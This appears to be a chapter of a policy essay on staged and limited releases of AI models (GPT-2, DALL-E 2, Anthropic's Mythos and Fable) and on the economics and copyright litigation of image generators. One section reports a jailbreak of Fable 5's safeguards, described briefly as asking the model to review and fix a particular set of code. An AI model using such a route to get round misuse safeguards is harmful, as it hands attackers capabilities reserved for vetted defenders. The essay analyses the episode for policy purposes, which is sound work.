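A contract with a partner can require tests before launch, but a developer can also get some testing without a licence by admitting a few chosen users before everyone else. The early users may find faults the developer missed, and because there are few of them, they can do little harm. The delay may also help people who don't use the model. For example, a software company can repair its programs before attackers get a tool that finds weaknesses in them.

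Limiting early access to a few users helps only if somebody uses the time to find faults or prepare defences. It stops helping once someone else releases an equally capable model, because people who were refused early access can then use that one instead.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2 is an unusually well-documented test of the idea. GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with abuse. The company had trained the model in four sizes, and in February it published only the smallest. In May it switched to a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

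| Released in 2019 | Weights | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 | A report on the release and a standard agreement for sharing models |
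| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 | An updated report and a better detector |

Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public had them. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), they could use the model only for research that OpenAI had approved, and had to report on it every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

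### What the partners found

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early experiment, they gave each version of the model the opening of a *New York Times* article, had it write 20 continuations, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as real *Times* articles.

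The Cornell team then repeated the study without hand-picking the best stories, which is closer to how a spammer would work. The table shows the resulting credibility scores. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

Doubling the model from 774 million weights to 1.5 billion raised its score by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous step. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full model. But it was comparing the full model with the one it had already released in August, so the 0.65-point increase from that earlier release no longer counted against publication.

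Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The altered models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. A detector built for Grover, a similar model, missed most of this text but rarely mistook human writing for machine writing, so it could still expose an account that posted a lot. If a detector catches only 2% of machine-written posts, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 200.

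Judging a single post is much harder. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 out of every million.

OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the model prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May. They found no sign that anyone was writing code for large-scale abuse, but acknowledged that governments and skilled criminal groups would be much harder to observe.

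### Two students and $50,000

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). A free copy had already been available for more than two months.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how two master's students at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 with no previous experience in language modelling. The students adapted Grover's code and built their own training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google supplied the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried, and they published the weights.

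Others had predicted this. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that a copy would cost $50,000 in computing, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. He expected the delay to last at least a couple of months, and it lasted about six.

The delay might have been shorter if other developers had not cooperated. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-sized model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had announced he would publish his copy, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face and the team behind Grover also withheld their largest models. OpenAI's example seems to have influenced several developers, but one team that disagreed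 was enough to make the full-sized model public.

### Were the nine months well spent?

The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI in February for showing the full model to journalists while keeping it from academics. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until someone has fixed it. EFF argued that no company could fix society's vulnerability to fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. OpenAI later addressed part of this criticism by giving four institutions access and releasing the larger versions, though most academics still had to wait.

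Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed down research on countermeasures more than it slowed down replication. OpenAI's experiments partly support him. Detectors trained on text from a large version of GPT-2 also worked well on text from smaller versions, but detectors trained on text from small versions did worse on text from large ones. Researchers with only the small models would have built weaker defences. OpenAI reduced this problem in May by publishing sample text from every size of the model, but outsiders still could not fine-tune the largest one to see how an attacker might evade detection.

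Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried that people would fake public support for a cause with thousands of short, varied comments, which are much harder to spot than copies of the same message. He too expected someone to publish a copy within months, and he accepted that the governments and large companies with most to gain could build their own. But he thought withholding GPT-2 would give lawmakers some time to respond and make researchers discuss the problem while the stakes were still fairly low.

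Howard saw merit in both positions. A delay meant that the technology did not take everyone by surprise, but it also kept the model from small organisations, while a foreign government with $100,000 to spend on disinformation could still obtain it. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should publish.

The staged release of GPT-2 produced useful research, but the partners could have done most of it with a public model. The case for waiting depends on defences being ready before the full model came out, and progress on those was modest. OpenAI published its best detector on the same day as the full model. OpenAI found no serious misuse, which is what we would expect if the delay worked, but also if GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

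Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release of GPT-2 was not particularly useful in itself, because the model was so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent for later models.

### Four and a half months with DALL-E 2

OpenAI followed that precedent with DALL-E 2. The preview began on 6 April 2022, and 138 days later anyone could download Stable Diffusion.

Vox reported that about 400 people could use DALL-E 2 at first, including OpenAI's employees and board members. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that a limited group was valuable because "there's a lot you can't predict". But a small group can easily miss an unusual kind of misuse. If one person in 1,000 would try it, the chance that a random group of 400 includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%. OpenAI had picked people it trusted, so the real chance was probably lower.

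OpenAI did learn from these users. Jang reported in May that the company had improved its text filters and its system for detecting violations. Early users also flagged biased pictures, which helped OpenAI develop the technique that made DALL-E 2's images of people more diverse.

These lessons mostly helped OpenAI run its own service. Other developers could copy its published method of filtering training data, but anyone who had already trained a model would have had to retrain it.

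People outside the industry could do even less with the time that limited access gave them. A woman worried about fake pictures of herself could not secure her holiday photographs the way a company patches its software. OpenAI also asked early users not to share realistic faces, so the public saw less of what such models could do.

A preview may even shorten the delay it is meant to provide. OpenAI's document on DALL-E 2's risks warned that demonstrating the technology could encourage others to invest in it. Brundage said some OpenAI researchers had been keen to release the model because they saw competitors catching up. Howard had said of GPT-2 that showing something is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology.

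Solaiman writes that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years, so Stable Diffusion's 12-day research stage was too short for it. She also concludes from the leak of the model's weights that a staged release needs protection against leaks.

### A head start for defenders

The previews of 2026 deal with a danger that people can prepare for more easily. In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. They use it to check their own products and other important code. The launch partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

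By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, or roughly 200 per partner. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported this figure and announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

This is better evidence for limited early access than anything from GPT-2 or DALL-E 2. A repaired flaw stays repaired, even if attackers later obtain the same model. EFF's objection to the comparison with responsible disclosure does not apply here, since most programs have somebody who can fix them.

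The figure of 10,000 flaws still needs some caution. It comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the programme's success, and it counts the flaws that partners found, whether or not they fixed them. A repair protects a hospital or a shop only after its staff install it. Other methods would also have found some of these flaws. The partners include some of the richest technology companies in the world, while many smaller companies had to wait.

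Anthropic has since made the arrangement more permanent by offering one model in two forms. Fable is for the general public and has safeguards that block or limit its use for risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through verification programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the 5.2 versions of both are the same underlying model. By default, the company keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

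In September 2026, OpenAI similarly reserved GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features for a small group. This kind of vetted access needs no fixed end date, but it will become less useful once people can get the same abilities from a model that requires no vetting.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

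The government cited national security but gave no details in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. If the jailbreak worked reliably, the public Fable 5 would be as useful to an attacker as Mythos, the version for vetted users, and restricting Mythos would achieve little.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any faults. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic thought that no company could prevent every jailbreak, and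 that applying this standard to the whole industry would therefore stop nearly all new releases.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the government did not publish its evidence. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, the order was disproportionate. The company's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good argument about marginal risk, but it covers only the flaws in the demonstration, and officials may have had evidence they did not share.

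The order also cut off the vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored the model to some American organisations with the government's approval. Customers of a hosted model therefore depend on permission that someone else can take away.

### Who should choose the first users?

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with about 20 government-approved partners. It released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. That is enough time for a security team to find and fix some urgent faults, but too short for most studies of how people will misuse a model.

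OpenAI objected to governments choosing a company's customers. Even people who want stricter safety rules have some reason to share that objection. Officials could favour companies with political connections, or exclude a foreign hospital that needs protection as much as an American one does. A start-up that must wait while its larger competitor gets early access may lose business for reasons unrelated to safety.

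There is also a reasonable case for government involvement. Officials may know from intelligence work which groups are planning attacks, and which power stations or banks most need early access. A developer earns money from the customers it admits and may want to please its largest ones. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they do so under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It complained that the June order did not meet this standard.

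A neutral body could choose the early users instead of the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a "staged release board" for this purpose. Testers chosen by the developer may worry that they will lose access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI, for example, agreed with its GPT-2 partners to block papers only on safety grounds, but either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. A board would remove that worry, and it could also choose testers whom the developer would not think of inviting.

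### How long does a head start last?

The available time depends on how soon someone publishes a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, but it looked only at cyber tasks. These estimates are close to the four and a half months between DALL-E 2's preview and the release of Stable Diffusion, and the six months it took someone to publish a full-sized copy of GPT-2.

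If the British estimate applied to Mythos Preview, its partners could have expected a comparable open model to appear between early August and early November 2026. That would leave enough time to repair many programs, but probably not the old equipment in factories and hospitals, which owners may replace only about every ten years.

An average gap can also mislead. Open models may catch up quickly in programming, where developers can easily check the answers, and more slowly in laboratory work. A model that matches another on a test may still be less reliable over a long attack, but an attacker only needs a model good enough for the target. A developer planning a preview therefore needs to estimate the gap for the specific danger that worries it. It should measure that gap from when it first has the model, since competitors will keep making progress before the preview begins.

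### One publisher is enough

One developer can make a model available to everyone, even if most others think it is too dangerous to publish. Suppose five developers have similar models and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the 20% applies to each six-month period, the chance that at least one publishes within a year rises to about 89%.

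Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, show that this can happen even if everyone involved wants what is best for the world. Each developer estimates how much harm a release would do, and some estimates will be too low. The developer with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release its model, so the group releases models too often. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

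The 67% figure holds only if the developers decide independently, which they rarely do. They read the same research and may make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time the evidence of danger is so clear that nobody publishes, and half the time it is misleading and each developer has a 40% chance of publishing. Each developer's overall chance of publishing is still 20%, but the chance that at least one publishes falls to 46%.

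Developers also influence each other directly. Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 after other researchers persuaded him to, but under DeepSeek's release levels, the requirements become easier to meet whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. A developer that expects others to publish soon may see little point in waiting. If this raised each of the five probabilities to 40%, the chance of at least one release would reach 92%.

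Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would take the others' views into account when deciding whether to act. Its effect depends on how much agreement the group requires before a release. The table assumes five developers, each with an independent 80% chance of correctly judging whether a release would do more good than harm.

| Rule for publishing | Chance that they publish a harmful model | Chance that they publish a beneficial model |
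|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may publish | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring unanimity here prevents nearly every harmful release but also blocks two-thirds of the beneficial ones. A majority vote does well at both preventing harmful releases and allowing beneficial ones, but nobody can make competing companies in several countries obey one. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded in a later version of their paper that the historical record does not clearly support conformity.

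The two Brown students acted alone when they published their copy of GPT-2. They knew OpenAI thought the full model should not be released yet, but they judged that it would do more good in the hands of researchers. More than two months later, OpenAI was still reporting no strong evidence of misuse, so the students may well have been right about GPT-2. The same reasoning would be much riskier with a model that could find thousands of serious, unrepaired software flaws.

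## Which ways of releasing a model make money?

The two Brown students who published a copy of GPT-2 had no business that depended on it, but most developers have investors, employees and server bills, so their release decisions also depend on who will pay them. A company can charge for every use of a model it hosts, but if it publishes the weights, it has to persuade people to buy something else, or to pay it for a service they could get elsewhere.

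### Paying for the model and paying for each picture

A developer pays for training once, before it has any customers, and then pays for computing each time someone makes an image. If it sells n images a day at a price p each, and each costs c to compute, it has n(p − c) a day left to cover training, salaries and profit.

API customers usually pay by volume, so the developer's income rises with its computing bill. Subscribers may pay the same amount whether they make ten images a month or thousands. If computing costs 1 cent an image, the developer loses money on a subscriber who pays $10 a month and makes more than 1,000 images, so it has to set limits or hope that most subscribers make fewer. A partner that licenses the model pays the developer a fee, and also pays for the computing if it runs the model itself.

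People who download the weights supply their own hardware and electricity. This saves the developer money, but it also means the developer can't charge them per request. It can still sell hosting, technical support, custom versions for businesses, or permission to use the model commercially.

### OpenAI's credits and Midjourney's subscriptions

When OpenAI began charging for DALL-E 2 in July 2022, it sold 115 credits for $15. One credit bought four images from a written prompt, so an image cost about 3.3 cents. Users also got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month.

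The free credits make it hard to estimate what DALL-E 2 earned. OpenAI's September figures work out to about 40 images per user each month, fewer than a user could make without paying. If people had paid for all 2 million images a day, sales would have been about $65,000 a day, or $24 million a year. The real figure was probably much lower, though some heavy users may have bought many credits.

Midjourney sold monthly subscriptions. In August 2022, a month after its open beta began, its founder, David Holz, said the company was already profitable, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. Midjourney had no outside investors. Holz said he wanted a place to work on interesting projects for years without pressure to sell the company or take it public.

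The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6* put the company's staff at 40 and its plans at $10 to $120 a month. Midjourney spent much of its revenue on computing and also had to pay Discord a share for each user. Discord had given Midjourney a ready-made interface and audience, but avoiding such payments is one reason for a company to build its own website.

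Midjourney publishes no accounts. Globes reports that the film studios suing it for copyright infringement put its revenue at more than $200 million in 2023 and about $300 million in 2024. These are the latest figures with a reasonably clear origin. In January 2026, AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) put revenue at $500 million without naming a source, and a month later the magazine put it at "over US $200m". Latka's *Midjourney revenue* (2026) treats the $500 million as an estimate for 2025.

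Latka also gives Midjourney 100,000 customers, which doesn't fit its other figures. Each customer would have to spend $2,000 a year to produce $200 million, but the most expensive plan costs $1,440. At the listed prices, reaching $200 million would take from 139,000 subscribers, if all bought the top plan, to 1.7 million, if all bought the cheapest. Even 1.7 million is only about 8% of the 21 million people who eventually joined Midjourney's Discord server.

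In March 2026, The Information described Midjourney as profitable but under growing pressure from Google, and suggested that Holz might have to accept venture capital after all. Midjourney had repeatedly postponed version 8 of its model. It was also spending money on other projects, and in June Holz showed a prototype ultrasound body scanner. Selling access to a private model had given a small company enough income to choose its own projects, but it still had to keep improving the model to retain its customers.

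Like Midjourney, the image platform Magnific grew without outside investors. Constantin (2026), in *Magnific passes $300M ARR, eyes $1bn and its first outside funding*, reported that it had passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. That figure measures sales, not what Magnific keeps after paying for computing.

### What happens when rivals host the same model?

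Suppose a company charges 4 cents an image, close to what DALL-E 2's users paid, and spends 1 cent an image on computing. If it sells 2 million images a day, it has 2,000,000 × $0.03, or $60,000, left each day. If training the model cost $6 million, the company recovers that in 100 days.

If the company publishes the weights, other companies can host the same model. Since their pictures are identical, they compete mainly on price, speed and convenience. If competition pushes the price down to 1.2 cents, 2 million images leave only $4,000 a day. Recovering the training cost would then take 1,500 days, or just over four years, and by then few people would want the model.

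| Situation | Price per image | Left over per day, at 2 million images | Days to recover $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer hosts the model | 4 cents | $60,000 | 100 |
| Rivals host the same weights | 1.2 cents | $4,000 | 1,500 |

The second row assumes that the developer keeps all its customers, which is optimistic. If it shared them equally with four rivals, it would have $800 a day. The rivals could manage on that more easily because they didn't have to pay for training. To earn $60,000 a day at the lower price, the developer would have to sell 30 million images a day, 15 times as many as before.

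A company with a private model can also lose its margin if a competitor trains an equally good model. But the competitor has to pay for training too, which somewhat limits how many companies try and how little they can charge.

### Stability AI's expensive gift

Stability AI sold computing time on its DreamStudio website, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the Getty case. But from the day it published Stable Diffusion, anyone could download the model for free, and the original licence let other companies sell access to it without paying Stability AI.

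By November 2025, Stability AI had raised more than $170 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its sales had fallen far short of its costs. The Register reported in April 2024 that the company had been on track in 2023 to spend $99 million on computing and take in $11 million in revenue. Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024.

We can't attribute this whole gap to open weights. A company can overspend on computing however it releases its models, and Stability AI was also training models for music, language and video. Midjourney had a popular product as well as a private model, so comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights. Still, the figures show that millions of downloads had not brought in nearly enough paying customers.

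Stability AI now charges a licence fee to businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue, and large companies may pay it to avoid a lawsuit. But the licence for the first Stable Diffusion is permanent, so Stability AI's paid models have to be enough better than its own free one to justify the fee.

In late 2026, the company is still in business and still defending itself in court against Getty Images.

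### Black Forest Labs keeps the best version

Robin Rombach and other researchers behind Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs, which was more cautious about giving models away. It launched Flux in August 2024 in three versions. Anyone could download the fastest version and use it commercially. The company published the weights of a better version for noncommercial use only. It kept the weights of the best version private and sold access to it through an API.

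The free versions let people try Flux, build tools for it and fine-tune it. A studio that likes the results can then buy a commercial licence or pay for the best model. Competing hosts cannot undercut Black Forest Labs on the best model because they don't have it. In December 2025, the company announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion. This shows that investors expected the business to do well, but not that it was already profitable.

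The table compares the four companies, but its last column is not a ranking because it mixes investment, which is money a company has received to spend, with revenue, which is money from customers.

| Company | What it sells | What it gives away | Dated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL-E 2) | Credits and API access | A monthly allowance of free credits | $15 for about 460 images, July 2022 |
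| Midjourney | Subscriptions | No weights | About $300 million in revenue in 2024, according to the studios' lawsuit |
| Stability AI | Hosted access and licences for larger businesses | Weights | More than $170 million in investment by November 2025 |
| Black Forest Labs | Access to its best model and commercial licences | Weights of its other models | $300 million in investment announced in December 2025 |

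### Why give the weights away?

A new company may release a model's weights because nobody will pay for the model yet. Midjourney had a head start with the public, and OpenAI had a famous name and Microsoft's money. An unknown developer without these advantages can attract users much faster by giving away a good model, and may hope to sell them a better one later.

Outsiders may also improve a published model at no cost to the developer. Within a week of Stable Diffusion's release, people had built tools that would have taken Stability AI's staff much longer to build. Both the developer and its competitors can add such improvements to their services.

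Companies that sell chips or cloud computing have a different reason to favor open weights. In the example above, suppose the lower price raises demand from 2 million images a day to 10 million. The amount left over for all the hosts falls from $60,000 to $20,000, but their spending on computing rises from $20,000 to $100,000. A chip company gains whichever host gets the customers, so it may be worthwhile for it to train a model and give it away.

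Publishing can also weaken a competitor. If the price of image generation collapses, a start-up that sells nothing else may not survive, but a larger company that earns most of its money from search or social media loses little. The larger company therefore has a reason to publish even if it never earns anything from the model.

As of 2026, Chinese developers provide the best evidence that publishing weights can make commercial sense to companies with strong models. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone sell access to its models without paying DeepSeek, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 even though the model nearly matched the best American systems. These companies also sell hosted access, so they compete with anyone else who runs their models.

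Publishing a model's weights helps its developer reach customers it might not otherwise get, such as a European bank that refuses to send its records to a server in China. Episodes like Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 after the July hack also improve a developer's reputation. But people who run the weights themselves don't have to pay the developer for each request.

The incentives differ between Chinese companies too. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can profit when customers rent its computers to run an open model, including one that another company trained. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no comparable business. Since they publish their weights, they or their backers must expect some benefit, but without the companies' financial accounts, outsiders can't tell whether the releases have earned back their cost.

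In the American dispute over open models, companies' positions only partly matched their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, signed the July letter defending open models, but so did OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models.

### Getty Images against Stability AI

Lawsuits can wipe out the profit from any kind of release. In early 2023, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for using millions of its pictures without permission to train Stable Diffusion.

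By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped its copyright claims over training and over the images that Stable Diffusion produced. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that British copyright law covers only copying within the United Kingdom, and witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training took place on servers abroad. Stability AI had also agreed to block the prompts that Getty complained about, which it could do on its own services but not on other people's copies of the model.

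Getty still argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" of its photographs, and that Stability AI had broken the law by importing them into Britain. The judge rejected this argument on 4 November 2025 (Smith, 2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decision in Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) summarises the ruling as holding that a model is not an infringing copy without proof that it contains or stores one.

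But she also found that offering the weights for download in Britain, where people then downloaded them, counted as importing them. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* adds that, if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability AI would have known or had reason to know it. So the company won this claim only because of how the judge defined a copy. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in November 2026. If Getty wins, publishing weights could create a liability in Britain that a company hosting the same model abroad might avoid.

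Hosting counted against Stability AI on a different claim. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermark on pictures because so many training images had it. The judge found that a few of these watermarks infringed Getty's trade marks, though she called her findings "extremely limited in scope".

Stability AI was responsible for the marks in pictures made through DreamStudio and its API, according to PPC Land's *High Court rules Stable Diffusion training does not infringe copyright*. It was not directly liable for the first versions of the model that people downloaded from the pages of the research group CompVis. Since those pages weren't Stability AI's, a developer that publishes weights on its own pages could still be liable.

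The company had argued that any responsibility lay with users, who typed the prompts. The judge disagreed, and Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) predicts that this finding will affect how companies design AI platforms. Many in the industry would still prefer that users be held responsible. Constantin quotes Magnific's chief executive as saying, "If you ask for Mickey Mouse and you get Mickey Mouse, that's on you."

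### The film studios against Midjourney

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney in California over both its training and the pictures it makes of their characters. The studios also say Midjourney contributed to copyright infringement by its users. In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to narrow those claims (Lidgett, 2026, *Midjourney Seeks To Narrow Disney AI Copyright Claims*).

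Midjourney relied on a Supreme Court ruling from March in favour of Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers had pirated music. According to Baker Botts' *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications Slammed Shut* (2026), the court held that a company is not liable just because it provides a service to the public and knows some people will use it to infringe copyright. The company must have intended the infringement, as shown by actively encouraging it or offering a service with no substantial lawful use.

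Image generators have lawful uses, so the studios need to show that Midjourney encouraged infringement. On 23 November, the judge signalled that he was inclined to let them try to prove this. Clough (2026), in *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*, reported that the judge doubted whether he could resolve a dispute about Midjourney's public image gallery at this early stage. The studios can probably continue with the claim, but they have not yet proved it.

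Midjourney's gallery is part of its hosted service. A developer that only publishes weights has no gallery and earns nothing from each new picture. It may find it easier to defend itself under the Cox ruling, unless its advertising encourages people to copy famous characters. No court has yet settled how that ruling applies to published weights.

Midjourney must also disclose its training data to the studios' lawyers, even though it kept its models private. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reported that on 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure requiring the company to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage controlled by those lawyers. Stable Diffusion's training data was public from the start, which made it easier for artists and photographers to look for their work.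 Midjourney's secrecy delayed such scrutiny, but the studios' lawyers can now examine its data thoroughly.

### The same training bill for everyone

The release method makes little difference to copyright claims about training, since the developer copies the pictures before deciding what to do with the model. American courts have not settled whether such copying is fair use, an exception that allows some use of protected work without permission. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes two rulings from June 2025 for developers of language models, though one judge warned that such copying would often be illegal.

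On 29 September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that the court counted harm to a potential market for licensing training data. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide the cases against image companies. Copyright owners will probably still cite it.

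Copyright claims could cost a developer a lot. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. A court might set a much lower figure for a picture, but at $3,000 each, the $170 million that Stability AI had raised would pay for only about 57,000 pictures. Midjourney could pay part of such a bill from its subscriptions, while a developer that gives its model away would owe just as much and have less income to pay it with.

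### When do profit and safety agree?

Hosting a model often lets a company both make money and limit misuse, as OpenAI expected of its GPT-3 API. A filter that blocks Disney characters may protect the company from a lawsuit, and one that blocks sexual pictures of real people may protect both those people and the company's reputation.

The two motives conflict when a safety measure turns away paying customers, or when a company could gain users by publishing a model that people will misuse. After Grok's January paywall, for example, paying users could still make the same images.

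Black Forest Labs' decision to hold back its best model made commercial sense and also kept the most capable version of Flux from people who would alter it. But the company divided its models by quality and permitted use rather than by danger, and the free versions were good enough to make the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to keep the weights private, so outsiders learn little about its motives from that decision. Its rejection of photographs with realistic faces in 2022 is better evidence of concern about misuse, because many customers wanted to edit them.

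A company's safety reason for withholding weights is also easier to believe if the company guards against the same danger in its API. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights, saying the model is good at hacking, but sells the same ability to anyone through its API without watching for abuse, that explanation will be hard to believe. It becomes much more plausible if DeepSeek also monitors API customers and vets those who want the riskiest features, though DeepSeek would still profit from having no competing hosts.

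The timing of a decision helps only if the company has said beforehand what would change its mind. OpenAI had not done so when it ended DALL-E 2's waitlist.

Internal records are usually better evidence than announcements, and lawsuits sometimes make them public. In the Getty case, the judge drew on messages in which Stability AI's staff discussed how often the watermarks appeared. Virginia claims that xAI loosened Grok's limits to catch up with its rivals, and internal records may similarly help test that claim if the state has to produce the documents behind it. Such records show what employees knew and argued about at the time. However, they often become public years after the release, and each side's lawyers choose the ones that help their case.
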